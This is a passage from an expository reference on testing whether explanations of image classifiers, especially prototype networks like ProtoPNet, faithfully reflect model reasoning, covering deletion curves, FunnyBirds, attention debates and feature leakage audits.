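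The difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

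Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness. Raters do not know how the model reasoned, or they would not need an explanation, so their ratings measure only how plausible the explanation seems. Comparing a highlighted region with a part that someone has marked as important has the same problem, because a network may be right for an odd reason, which a faithful explanation would highlight. Users performing better with explanations is not evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary text classifier whose explanations highlight random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust it, although the highlights had nothing to do with its decisions.

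Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. They consider it unproductive to keep proving that methods are not perfectly faithful.

### Exact sums and misleading pictures

An explanation needs to be tested even when it is built into the model, as ProtoPNet's is. ProtoPNet's logit is exactly the weighted sum of its similarity scores, so a list of all 2,000 terms would correctly account for that last step. But the user sees only a few of the terms, each beside a box on the photograph. Suppose a prototype contributes 4 points to the clay-coloured sparrow logit, the box surrounds the head, and painting over the head lowers the contribution only to 3.5. The points still add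 up to the logit, but most of the 4 points did not depend on the pixels in the box.

Tomczyk and colleagues apply this reasoning to their own classifier, IsoPartFormer, which processes each part of the bird separately. They note that its terms add up exactly to the logit, but so do those of any network with a linear last layer. They therefore removed parts from 200 test photographs of birds and checked whether each part's stated contribution predicted the effect of removing it. The rank correlation was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer, 0.34 for PDiscoFormer, 0.17 for ProtoPNet and 0.11 for ProtoViT. Their ProtoPNet used a small vision transformer, in which every latent patch can contain information from the whole image, so a convolutional version might do better.

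### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve extends this test from single regions to an entire ranking. The experimenter removes regions from the photograph one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the score after each removal. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the regions in the same order. If the ranking is right, the score should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

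Suppose a photograph has five regions, and the probability of "clay-coloured sparrow" is the sum of 40 percentage points for the head, 30 for the wing, 10 for the tail, 10 for the branch and none for the sky. An explanation ranks the regions in that order.

| Regions removed or restored so far | Probability during deletion | Probability during insertion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0% |
| Head | 50% | 40% |
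| Head, wing | 20% | 70% |
| Head, wing, tail | 10% | 80% |
| Head, wing, tail, branch | 0% | 90% |
| All five | 0% | 90% |

Researchers usually summarize each curve by the area under it. With the points joined by straight lines and the horizontal axis scaled to length 1, the area is 25 for deletion, where lower is better, and 65 for insertion, where higher is better. A ranking that wrongly puts the branch first gets 35 for deletion and 55 for insertion.

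In this example, the two areas add up to 90 for any ranking, so the insertion curve provides no extra information. This is because each region contributes a fixed amount whatever else is visible. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and point out that tests of heat maps commonly rely on it. Now suppose the network gives 90% whenever the head or the wing is visible, and 0% otherwise. A ranking that starts with the head and wing has a deletion area of 27 and an insertion area of 81. A ranking that starts with the head and ends with the wing has an area of 81 for both. The two rankings tie on insertion, but the second scores three times as badly on deletion. If the user only wants to know what is sufficient for the prediction, the second ranking has no fault, because the head alone is enough.

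Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, drew similar curves for attention maps on the CUB-200-2011 photographs. They divided each picture into 14 by 14 patches and masked them in steps of 5%, once starting from the most highlighted patch and once from the least. They compared two vision transformers, one first trained to classify birds and the other to write captions for them. Both then learned the final classification task. If a map is right, the network should be sensitive to losing highly ranked patches and robust to losing low-ranked ones. The caption-trained network was more sensitive to losing highly ranked patches, but the other network was slightly more robust to losing low-ranked ones.

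Comparing different networks in this way is risky, because a fragile network's curve can fall quickly even if the explanation is poor. Tomczyk and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring how much each curve improves on the curve for a random order of parts. On this measure, ProtoPNet gains 10.7 points for deletion and 9.5 for insertion. A newer prototype method by Zhu and colleagues gains slightly less, 9.0 and 9.3 points, but its stated contributions better predict the effect of removing single parts, with a rank correlation of 0.23 compared with 0.17 for ProtoPNet.

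### The problem of unnatural images

An image of a sparrow with a grey rectangle in place of its head is unlike anything in the training data. If the score falls, the cause could be the missing head or the strange rectangle. This objection applies to every test that edits pixels, and researchers have answered it in several ways.

The simplest answer is to fill the removed area with something less disruptive. Kibria and Lafond use the median colour of the training images because black patches may be less like the images the network was trained on. However, the choice of filling can change the result. Tomczyk and colleagues removed parts from photographs and measured how much of the evidence credited to those parts remained in PDiscoFormer. They found that 66% remained with the average colour and 108% with blurring.

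A generative model can instead fill the region with something realistic, but it might add another sparrow's head and restore the evidence. Researchers can also delete the same kind of region from the training images and retrain the network. The new network has then been trained on altered pictures, but the result may not apply to the original network, whose explanation was being tested.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids the problem by including incomplete objects in the training data. The dataset contains 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species, and the researchers can render any bird without its beak, eyes, wings, feet or tail. Each species is a fixed combination of these five parts, drawn from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 6 pairs of wings, 4 kinds of feet and 9 tails. For half of the training pictures, a random number of parts is removed, from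 none to all five. If several species share the parts that remain, the network learns to treat all those species as equally correct. A bird without a tail is therefore an ordinary input at test time, and a fall in the score is much easier to attribute to the missing tail.

The drawback is that the images are less realistic. Hesse and colleagues found that more natural backgrounds and textured parts hardly affected the results, but they still recommend testing explanations on real photographs as well. Their main test also relies on the linearity assumption, because it removes one part at a time. If the network can recognise a species from either its beak or its tail, removing each part separately would make both look unimportant.

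### FunnyBirds and the prototype network

The main FunnyBirds test, single deletion, ranks a bird's five parts by how much the logit falls when each is removed and compares this ranking with the one in the explanation. If $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation for picture $n$, the score over $N$ pictures is

$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0.5 means no relation on average, and 0 means every ranking is backwards. ProtoPNet scored 0.24 in 2023, the lowest of the methods that could produce a ranking. That is an average correlation of −0.52, so its explanations tended to rank the least important parts highest. Hesse and colleagues attributed the result to poor localisation and to similarities that make little sense to people.

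In *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) argued that the test misrepresented ProtoPNet's explanations. Hesse and colleagues had drawn a box around each prototype's match, spread the prototype's contribution over the whole box, and counted how much fell on each part of the bird. With a box that covers most of the bird, this method assigns importance to both the eyes and the tail, even if the match is only at the tail. In one example, the boxes gave the eyes an importance of 333, although the similarity maps gave them none. Opłatek and colleagues instead multiplied each similarity map by the prototype's output weight and added up the results.

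For one of their sample pictures, removing parts gives the true order as foot, beak, eye, wing, tail. The boxes and the similarity maps are then compared with this order for the same network and logit. The order from the boxes is tail, beak, eye, foot, wing, which has a correlation of −0.3 with the true order and scores 0.35. The order from the similarity maps is eye, beak, foot, tail, wing, which has a correlation of 0.5 and scores 0.75.

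After submitting the paper, Opłatek and colleagues discovered that most of the problem came from an error in the published FunnyBirds code for ProtoPNet. Correcting it raised the single deletion score from 0.24 to 0.75, even with boxes.

| FunnyBirds check | Published code, boxes | Corrected code, boxes | Corrected code, similarity maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single deletion: stated importance matches the effect of removal | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
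| Target sensitivity: explanations for two other species highlight the parts each shares with the bird | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Prediction stays the same when only the important parts remain | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Prediction changes when the important parts are removed | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Important parts are enough to identify the species | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Unimportant parts are left out | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

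Switching from boxes to similarity maps improves three scores and lowers the other three. Boxes have an advantage on the scores that drop because a box around nearly the whole bird marks nearly every part as important. Keeping all those parts preserves the prediction, and removing them changes it, whichever parts the network used.

ProtoPNet scored 0.83 on single deletion, higher than any of the 24 scores that Hesse and colleagues originally reported for combinations of networks and explanation methods. But this result is for one ProtoPNet built on a ResNet-50. In earlier experiments by Opłatek and colleagues, which used their own code and newly trained networks, the similarity maps scored 0.73 with a ResNet-50, 0.48 with a VGG-19 and 0.49 with a DenseNet-169. For the last two networks, the stated importance of a part was unrelated to the effect of removing it. ProtoPNet's low target sensitivity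 also remains a weakness. BagNet, which classifies small image patches separately and adds up the results, scored 0.99 on that check, so its explanations are much better at showing which parts support one species over another.

### Randomising the weights

Researchers can also leave the photograph alone and randomise the network's weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) proposed this test for maps that highlight parts of an image, and Hanawa and colleagues used it to check similarity measures. An explanation that stays the same when the weights are randomised cannot depend on what the network learned. A program that only traced the sparrow's outline would fail this test, even if its pictures looked sensible.

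The result depends on which weights the experimenter randomises. In the 2 by 2 class activation map, the clay-coloured sparrow weights (2, 1) give values of 0 for the sky, 15 for the head, 7 for the wing and 2 for the branch. Replacing them with random weights of (1, 3) changes the values to 0, 15, 16 and 1. The rank correlation between the two maps is still 0.8, because the latent patches on the bird contain larger numbers than those on the background. A test that randomised only the class weights could therefore make it look as if the map hardly uses them, even though it does. Randomising the earlier layers as well would also change the latent patches.

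When Tomczyk and colleagues randomised IsoPartFormer's class prototypes, and then also the last layers of its vision transformer, the rank correlation between the old and new contributions fell to zero and accuracy fell almost to chance. Its explanations therefore depend on what the network learned. This test can rule out an explanation, but passing it gives little reason to believe one, because a method that reversed the correct ranking of regions would also produce different rankings for trained and random networks.

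### Is attention an explanation?

The best-known dispute about faithfulness concerns attention weights in networks that classify text. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace looked for different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction for the same text. They argued that if very different weights produce the same prediction, the original weights cannot be the explanation for it. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*.

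A small example shows why people disagree about such a test. Suppose the latent patches at the sparrow's head and wing are both (3, 3). Attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give the same weighted sum, (3, 3), as weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Swapping the weights doesn't change the prediction, so they don't show what it depends on. But some people want to know which weights the network used, and they can still get a definite answer.

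Jacovi and Goldberg trace the dispute to two different assumptions about what makes reasoning the same. Jain and Wallace relied on the "prediction assumption" that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly, so its explanations should be similar too. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the "model assumption" that two models which always make the same predictions reason in the same way. They objected to choosing attention weights separately for each text, because a network's weights are learned in training and can't take arbitrary values. They trained complete alternative models that copied the original's predictions but had different attention weights. They also found that some attention weights carry useful information about a model's behaviour.

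The model assumption is too strong when the question is which cases drive a decision. Suppose one classifier learns a weight vector and another copies the same vector from a training photograph. Under this assumption, a correct explanation of the first would also have to be correct for the second, although only the second uses a stored case.

The dispute is not fully settled, and image researchers now tend to measure how well attention maps do on particular tests. FunnyBirds includes attention rollout, a method that combines the attention weights of all layers into one map. On a vision transformer, it scored 0.76 for single deletion. Two gradient-based methods scored lower, with 0.70 for Grad-CAM, a relative of the class activation map, and 0.65 for integrated gradients. By this standard, attention is a fairly good guide to which parts matter. But attention rollout produces the same map whichever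 species is being explained, so the target sensitivity check could not be applied to it, and it cannot explain why the network preferred a clay-coloured sparrow to a Brewer's sparrow.

### Why good tests can disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe such tests with a single formula:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e;x) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\,\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

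To test an explanation $e$ of photograph $x$, an experimenter chooses which altered inputs to compare with the original ($\nu$), how to assess the model's response to each comparison $\omega$ ($\ell$), and how to combine the assessments ($\mathcal{A}$). A deletion curve uses copies of the photograph without its top-ranked regions and averages the fall in the model's score. An insertion curve uses copies with only the top-ranked regions and averages the score itself. Single deletion pairs the effect of removing each part with that part's stated importance and combines the pairs with a rank correlation.

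Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published criteria in this form. Two check whether the explanation's numbers match the observed changes in the score. Three check whether disturbing the highlighted features changes the score. The other three check whether the highlighted features are enough on their own or whether the remaining features make little difference.

They then constructed a case in which these standards conflict. A model gives an input with four features a score of 20, and removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. If the features are a sparrow's head, wing, tail and feet, the three explanations they compare are these:

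| Importance given to head, wing, tail, feet | Two highest | Average squared error in predicted changes (lower is better) | Score lost when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Score lost when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | Head, wing | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Wing, tail | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Tail, feet | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. The top row perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, yet keeping only the head and wing retains just 1 of the 20 points. This is possible because the features work in combination, so the effect of removing two is not the sum of the effects of removing each.

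The numbers in the table are exact, so more precise measurement would not settle this disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness means accuracy about the model, but that a highlighted region does not come with a definite claim to check. A user could take it to mean that the region is necessary for the prediction or that it is sufficient. The right test therefore depends on how people will use the explanation.

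Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send to people they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 points, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A method proposed by researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, splits the 4 points equally between credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons would name the late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either the late payments or the enquiries. Whether the notice is faithful depends on whether it should divide up responsibility for the score or show applicants what to check.

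The argument does not show how often criteria conflict in practice, because the example with four features was built to make them conflict. It also applies only to explanations that score or select features of the input, and only to tests that leave the model unchanged, which excludes weight randomisation. A prototype explanation includes the further claim that the highlighted region resembles a training patch and that this resemblance contributed to the prediction. Removing regions and looking at the final score is not enough to test that claim.

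### Five levels for prototype explanations

In their survey of medical imaging, Le and colleagues recommend testing prototype explanations at five levels:

1. Some networks combine prototypes with other information. If the experimenter switches off the prototype branch, how much does the prediction change?
2. If the experimenter removes the highlighted region, does its similarity to the prototype fall?
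3. If the experimenter removes the prototype, does the prediction change?
4. Do medical experts find that the prototype shows something clinically meaningful?
5. Do clinicians make better decisions with the explanation than with the prediction alone?

The second and third levels test faithfulness. The fourth concerns meaning and the fifth usefulness, so Le and colleagues keep them separate. A prototype could respond to the right region and still have almost no weight in the prediction. It could also strongly influence the prediction by detecting a text marker on an X-ray, which would make its explanation faithful but medically useless. A network such as ProtoPNet computes its logits only from prototypes, so it does not need to be tested at the first level.

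Le and colleagues chose 101 core papers from 486 studies that use prototypes in medical imaging. Of the 26 core papers with explicit explanations, only four test faithfulness. Twenty of the 26 show parts of images, and six show whole cases. Most of the papers that don't test faithfulness show a few selected pictures, check whether heat maps overlap with areas that experts marked, or report scores for the prototypes themselves. The survey selected classification and segmentation papers partly for introducing new prototype designs, so the proportion that test faithfulness may be different in everyday applications. These papers also had to report accuracy with the prototype component removed or altered, which shows whether prototypes help a network overall but not whether the explanation of any one prediction is right.

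The four studies test different things. Gautam and colleagues replaced the pixels that a prototype's heat map marked as unimportant and checked whether the similarity score stayed the same, which is a second-level test. Le and colleagues place the other three studies at the third level. Wei and colleagues removed the most important points of a brain scan first, much as in a deletion curve, and Djoumessi and colleagues kept only the patches most similar to the prototypes, as in an insertion curve. Both then looked at the prediction. This tests whether a region affects the prediction, but not whether it does so through a given prototype, since the region can also act through other prototypes. Only Nauta and colleagues, who developed PIP-Net, switched prototypes off directly, after adding artefacts to the images.

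None of the 26 studies tests both the second and third levels. To test both, a study would remove the highlighted region and measure how much the prototype's similarity score falls, then restore the region, delete the prototype and measure how much the prediction changes.

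## Whether the evidence comes from the highlighted region

A box around the sparrow's head marks pixels, but the classifier computes its logits from latent patches. Using the box to explain the logits therefore requires assuming that the features at an object part mainly encode the image region where that part is. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas et al., 2026) calls this the locality assumption.

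Part attention relies on the assumption that a latent patch contains information only about the pixels underneath it, because it gives weight to the patch and then colours those pixels. Prototypes rely on the same assumption for both the new photograph and the training photograph. Suppose the latent patch at the new sparrow's head also contains information about its wing bars, and so does the prototype copied from a training sparrow's head. Some of the similarity score of 3.95 would then come from comparing wings, but the picture would wrongly show the user only the two heads, even though every number in the explanation was correct.

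The evidence may come from outside the highlighted region if a latent patch contains information from elsewhere in the image, or if the patch's position in the feature map does not match the position of the pixels that produced it.

### When a map points to the wrong place

*Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) uses a network of two convolutional layers to prove that a value's position in the output can differ from the position of the pixel that produced it. Each layer has one three-by-three filter with a 1 in its upper-left corner and zeros elsewhere, so it copies the value one step up and to the left of the filter's centre. The input is a 3 by 3 picture that is blank except for a 1 in the upper-left pixel. The first layer moves the 1 to the centre. The second layer moves its filter two positions at a time and produces a 2 by 2 output with the 1 in the lower right. ProtoPNet's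 display method would enlarge this output and highlight the lower right of the picture, although only the upper-left pixel had any effect.

A trained network has many filters that do not all shift in the same direction, so its maps are unlikely to be this misleading. Luo and colleagues' finding that influence is strongest at the centre of a receptive field also supports this. But ProtoPNet's display method enlarges the similarity map without using the network's filters, so it does not test whether the evidence comes from the highlighted region. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* gives the example of a network that swaps the rows and columns of its feature map. ProtoPNet takes the best match from anywhere in the map, so its predictions would stay the same while most of its boxes moved to the wrong place.

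The paper also criticizes the size of the box. The box always surrounds the top 5% of pixels, but in most of the networks that researchers had used for prototypes, every latent patch can depend on every pixel. The lowest average the paper gives is for VGG-19, where a latent patch can depend on about 70% of the photograph. The rule for receptive fields gives the same figure. A latent patch in the middle of VGG-19's feature map has a field 268 pixels wide, which is wider than the photograph, and only patches nearer the edges miss some of it.

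PixPNet, the network the paper introduces, uses only architectures in which each latent patch depends on only part of the photograph. It computes exactly which pixels those are and assigns the similarity score to all of them. The resulting map is coarser than ProtoPNet's, but no pixel outside the highlighted region can have affected the score. The region includes every pixel that could affect the score, though many of them may have almost no influence in a trained network.

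### Changing only the pixels outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much pixels outside the box can change a trained network's similarity score for the region inside it. For each test photograph of a bird, they took the prototype with the highest similarity score and drew a box around the top 10% of pixels in its enlarged similarity map, which gives a larger box than ProtoPNet's own. They then used 40 gradient steps to search for small changes to the pixels outside the box that would lower the score as much as possible, while keeping the pixels inside the same. If the score depended only on the pixels inside the box, it would not change.

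With $b$ and $\bar b$ for the boxes before and after the change, and $g$ and $\bar g$ for the prototype's highest similarity score, their measures of location change and activation change are averages over all photographs of

$$1-\frac{|b\cap \bar b|}{|b\cup \bar b|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{g-\bar g}{g}$$

If a box 50 pixels wide moves 10 pixels sideways, the location change is 33%. A third measure, rank change, counts how many prototypes of other species come to rank above the chosen one. Sacha and colleagues also recorded the loss of accuracy. They trained each design three times on a ResNet-34.

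| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6%, 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8%, 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5%, 70.4% |

An activation change of 23.7% would lower the sparrow's head score from 3.95 to about 3.0 without any change to the head. The activations of TesNet, a relative of ProtoPNet, are much harder to change this way. Sacha and colleagues suspect that this is because TesNet projects latent patches onto its prototypes instead of measuring squared distances, since removing its special loss terms made little difference. ProtoPNet's activation changed by only 7.0% on VGG-16, which is consistent with VGG-16's smaller receptive field.

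These are worst cases, because the search looks for the changes that do the most damage. An ordinary change of background would probably do far less. Ordinary classifiers also lose accuracy when someone alters their inputs in this way, so the fall in accuracy is weaker evidence about the boxes than the change in activation. The experiment still shows that a region's score depends partly on pixels the user is told to ignore.

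Training can also remove much of this dependence. Sacha and colleagues covered random rectangles of the training photographs with grey or noise, which reduced ProtoPNet's activation change to 5.0% and raised its accuracy to 78.6%. They also tried adding a loss term that compares the similarity map of a full photograph with the map of the same photograph after masking everything outside the highlighted region. With both techniques, the activation change fell to 1.7% and the location change to 8.5%, at an accuracy of 76.5%. The added loss term made training take about 40% longer.

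### Tracing the score back to the pixels

If the similarity score is sound and only the picture is inaccurate, a better method of drawing the picture should be enough, without retraining. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) compared ProtoPNet's enlarged maps with two methods that start from the best-matching latent patch and work backwards through the network. SmoothGrad averages the gradient of the score over noisy copies of the photograph. Prototype Relevance Propagation (PRP) divides the score among the inputs of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

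The comparison used a short deletion test. It masked up to 2% of the photograph, starting with the pixels that each method ranked highest, and measured how much of the similarity score remained. Lower numbers are better, and the maximum appears to be 200, which means the score never fell.

| Network and photographs | Enlarged map | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19, cropped birds | 82 | 74 | 77 |
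| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cropped birds | 78 | 74 | 62 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, uncropped birds | 196 | 181 | 153 |

These figures are for the prototypes' source images, and test photographs gave the same pattern. For ProtoTree, masking the pixels that the enlarged map ranks highest has almost no effect. For ProtoPNet, the other methods have only a small advantage, probably because a random guess has a good chance of hitting the bird in a cropped photograph.

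Inaccurate pictures can make a network look worse than it is. In ProtoTree's own pictures, 35.4% of its prototypes showed background, meaning that less than 5% of the highlighted pixels lay on the bird. With PRP's pictures, the share was 0.5%, a single prototype. A user who relied on ProtoTree's pictures would have wanted to discard about 70 prototypes, nearly all of which responded to the bird. Inaccurate pictures can also hide real flaws. Earlier work on PRP found that ProtoPNet's boxes can obscure a prototype's reliance on something irrelevant, such as a watermark.

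Wolf and colleagues wanted maps with stronger guarantees. They call an explanation faithful only if it satisfies a list of axioms, which is a narrower use of the word than in this reference. One axiom, for example, requires a pixel that has no effect on the output to get no credit, and another requires the credits to add up to the change in the output. ProtoPNet's maps violate both. Shapley values, an idea from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, satisfy the whole list. If $P$ is the set of all pixels and $f(S)$ is the squared distance to a prototype when only the pixels in $S$ are visible, then the credit of pixel $i$ is

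$$\psi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big(f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big)$$

A pixel's credit is the average effect of revealing it, taken over every order in which all the pixels could be revealed. For example, suppose there are just two regions, the head and the wing, and the squared distance to a head prototype is 4 when both are hidden, 2 when only the head is visible, 3 when only the wing is visible and 0 when both are visible. Revealing the head lowers the distance by 2 if it comes first and by 3 if it comes second, so its credit is −2.5. Revealing the wing lowers the distance by 1 or 2, so its credit is −1.5. The wing therefore accounts for more than a third of the drop in distance, even though ProtoPNet would put its box around the head.

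An exact calculation would need a separate run of the network for every possible set of pixels. Wolf and colleagues approximated it by passing means and variances through the network, after removing the logarithm from ProtoPNet's similarity score. They then deleted pixels from the prototypes' source images, where the squared distance to the prototype starts at zero. For birds, deleting the pixels that their method ranked highest raised this distance by 3.7 on average, compared with 0.0004 for the pixels that ProtoPNet's maps ranked highest. The gaps were similarly large for dogs and chest X-rays.

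The new maps are harder to interpret. Most of the bird prototypes cover the head and body together, and the maps include large areas of background, which Wolf and colleagues take as evidence that a prototype encodes most of the photograph. The deletion tests on ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 seem to suggest the opposite, because the similarity score fell steeply before 2% of the pixels were removed. Both can be true, since a few pixels may be indispensable to a match while many others contribute a little. Shapley values also depend on what replaces the hidden pixels, so they have the same problem with unnatural images.

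By the end of 2023, there was a strong case that ProtoPNet's boxes did not reliably show where the evidence came from. For convolutional networks, the problem was mainly with the boxes themselves. Better maps usually still highlighted the bird, and simple changes to training made the scores depend more on local regions. Vision transformers are a harder problem because self-attention gives every latent patch direct access to the whole image.

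### Reading the wing from the head

Aniraj, Dantas and two of their colleagues on the 2026 paper had earlier built PDiscoFormer. In the 2026 paper, Aniraj and colleagues tested whether the vector that such a model computes for a part describes that part. The bird dataset lists 312 attributes for its photographs, such as a hooked bill or a blue wing, and most of them belong to a particular body part. For each discovered part, they trained a linear classifier to predict the attributes of all the parts from that part's vector alone. If each vector mainly describes its own part, the head vector should predict head attributes well and wing attributes poorly.

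Their measure, part specificity, is the difference between right and wrong parts. For a body part $g$,

$$\mathrm{PS}_g=\frac{1}{|K_g^+|}\sum_{k\in K_g^+}\mathrm{mAP}_g^k-\frac{1}{|K_g^-|}\sum_{k\in K_g^-}\mathrm{mAP}_g^k$$

where $K_g^+$ contains the discovered parts that match $g$ and $K_g^-$ contains the rest. The mean average precision, $\mathrm{mAP}_g^k$, is 1 if the classifier for part $k$ ranks every photograph with an attribute of $g$ above every photograph without it. If the head vector reaches 0.50 for head attributes and the other vectors reach 0.48, the specificity is 0.02.

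A low value does not prove leakage, because a bird with a brown head often has brown wings, and a head vector without leakage would still predict wing colour fairly well. Aniraj and colleagues therefore computed everything in two ways. In late masking, the usual method, the network processes the whole photograph and the part mask selects latent patches at the end. In early masking, the mask blocks attention between parts in every layer, so nothing can leak. Natural correlations between head and wing colour affect both methods, so a gap between their results points to leakage.

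| Network | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

The face photographs come from CelebA, whose 40 attributes include wearing a hat and smiling. Such attributes are less related to each other than the colours of a bird's head and wing, which probably explains why early masking scores so much higher on faces. In the full comparison, early masking beat late masking for every network that allowed both. On birds, the gap ranges from nearly fourfold for DINOv3 to about 20% for MAE, a network that learned by filling in hidden patches. Networks trained to keep their features local also had low specificity with late masking. Segment Anything, the best of them on faces, scored 0.094.

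A finding such as fluid can appear in different places on a chest X-ray, so Aniraj and colleagues instead measured how often the part that most strongly predicts a finding overlaps the area that radiologists marked. Any overlap counted. With RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, the two overlapped in 53% of cases with late masking and 62% with early masking. From late to early masking, the share rose from 40% to 90% for collapsed lung and fell from 43% to 36% for lung lesions. All the results for collapsed lung are multiples of 10%, which suggests that they come from very few X-rays.

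The group's proposed remedy runs the image through a transformer twice, which roughly doubles the computation. The first pass finds the parts, and the second processes each part with early masking and helps train the part finder. Overlap on X-rays rose from 58% to 76%, and specificity rose from 0.017 to 0.167 on faces but only from 0.035 to 0.056 on birds. A version with soft masks, which let through a little information from outside each part, reached only 28% overlap on X-rays.

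Part specificity measures what information a part's vector contains. A species classifier might ignore the wing information in the head vector, and then its explanation could still be right. To find out whether leakage affects a decision, an experimenter has to block it and see whether the decision changes.

### The isolation audit

Tomczyk and colleagues did this with what they call an isolation audit. They first let a trained classifier choose its regions as usual, using the whole photograph. Then they passed each region's latent patches through the transformer with only the extra tokens that belong to no patch, so that a bird's head, for example, could no longer receive information from the wing. Finally, they applied the classifier's normal decision rule to the results.

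They also measure leakage by editing pixels. Let $e_n$ be the evidence that a classifier credits to region $n$ of the original photograph. Let $a_n$ be the evidence it credits to the same region when that is the only region left, and $r_n$ the evidence when that is the only region missing. Cross-part conflation $C$ and retained evidence $R$ are

$$C=\frac{\sum_n |a_n-e_n|}{\sum_n |e_n|}\qquad\text{and}\qquad R=\frac{\sum_n |r_n|}{\sum_n |e_n|}$$

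Suppose the head provides 4 units of evidence and the wing provides 2. If removing the wing reduces the head's evidence to 3 units, and removing the head reduces the wing's to 1.5, the total loss is 1.5 of 6 units, so cross-part conflation is 25%. If the head's location still provides 3.2 units after the head is removed, and the wing's location still provides 1.6 after the wing is removed, the classifier retains 4.8 of 6 units, or 80% of its evidence. Both percentages should be close to zero.

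The table shows accuracy on the bird photographs, retained evidence with the average colour as filling, and the rank correlation between claimed and actual effects in the removal test. In the retrained versions, the last four blocks of the transformer and the output layers could adapt to isolated regions.

| Classifier | Original accuracy | Isolated | Isolated, retrained | Retained evidence | Rank correlation |
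|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 83.7% | 0.17 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 83.7% | 0.14 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 82.5% | 0.11 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 66.0% | 0.34 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% | 85.6% | 0.23 |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% | 11.6% | 0.04 |

ProtoViT's accuracy falls almost to the 0.5% expected from guessing. The vision transformer version of ProtoPNet loses about half its accuracy. In the first five classifiers, between 66% and 86% of the evidence for a part remains after the part has been removed.

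ProtoViT's cross-part conflation is only 9.8%, compared with 49.0% for ProtoPNet, but retained evidence is the more informative measure for ProtoViT. Cross-part conflation removes only the other regions, and ProtoViT's regions cover 16% of the photograph on average, so most of the bird can remain visible and still contribute evidence.

SOP (Sum-of-Parts) encodes groups of features separately by design and passes the audit easily, but this does not make its explanations any better at showing which region mattered. The 20 groups it selects for a photograph overlap almost completely, so they hardly explain separate regions, and the contributions it assigns them are almost unrelated to the effects of removing them.

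With DINOv2's largest transformer, the method of Zhu and colleagues classified only 9.3% of 300 test photographs correctly from the isolated foreground, but 90.0% from the isolated background. Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that this network stores its evidence about the species in background patches. However, isolated background patches cannot take in information from the foreground, and habitat alone is unlikely to identify 90% of birds from 200 species. The region that the model treats as background therefore probably includes much of the bird. Under either explanation, the highlighted foreground does not show where most of the evidence is.

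### Are isolated parts a fair test?

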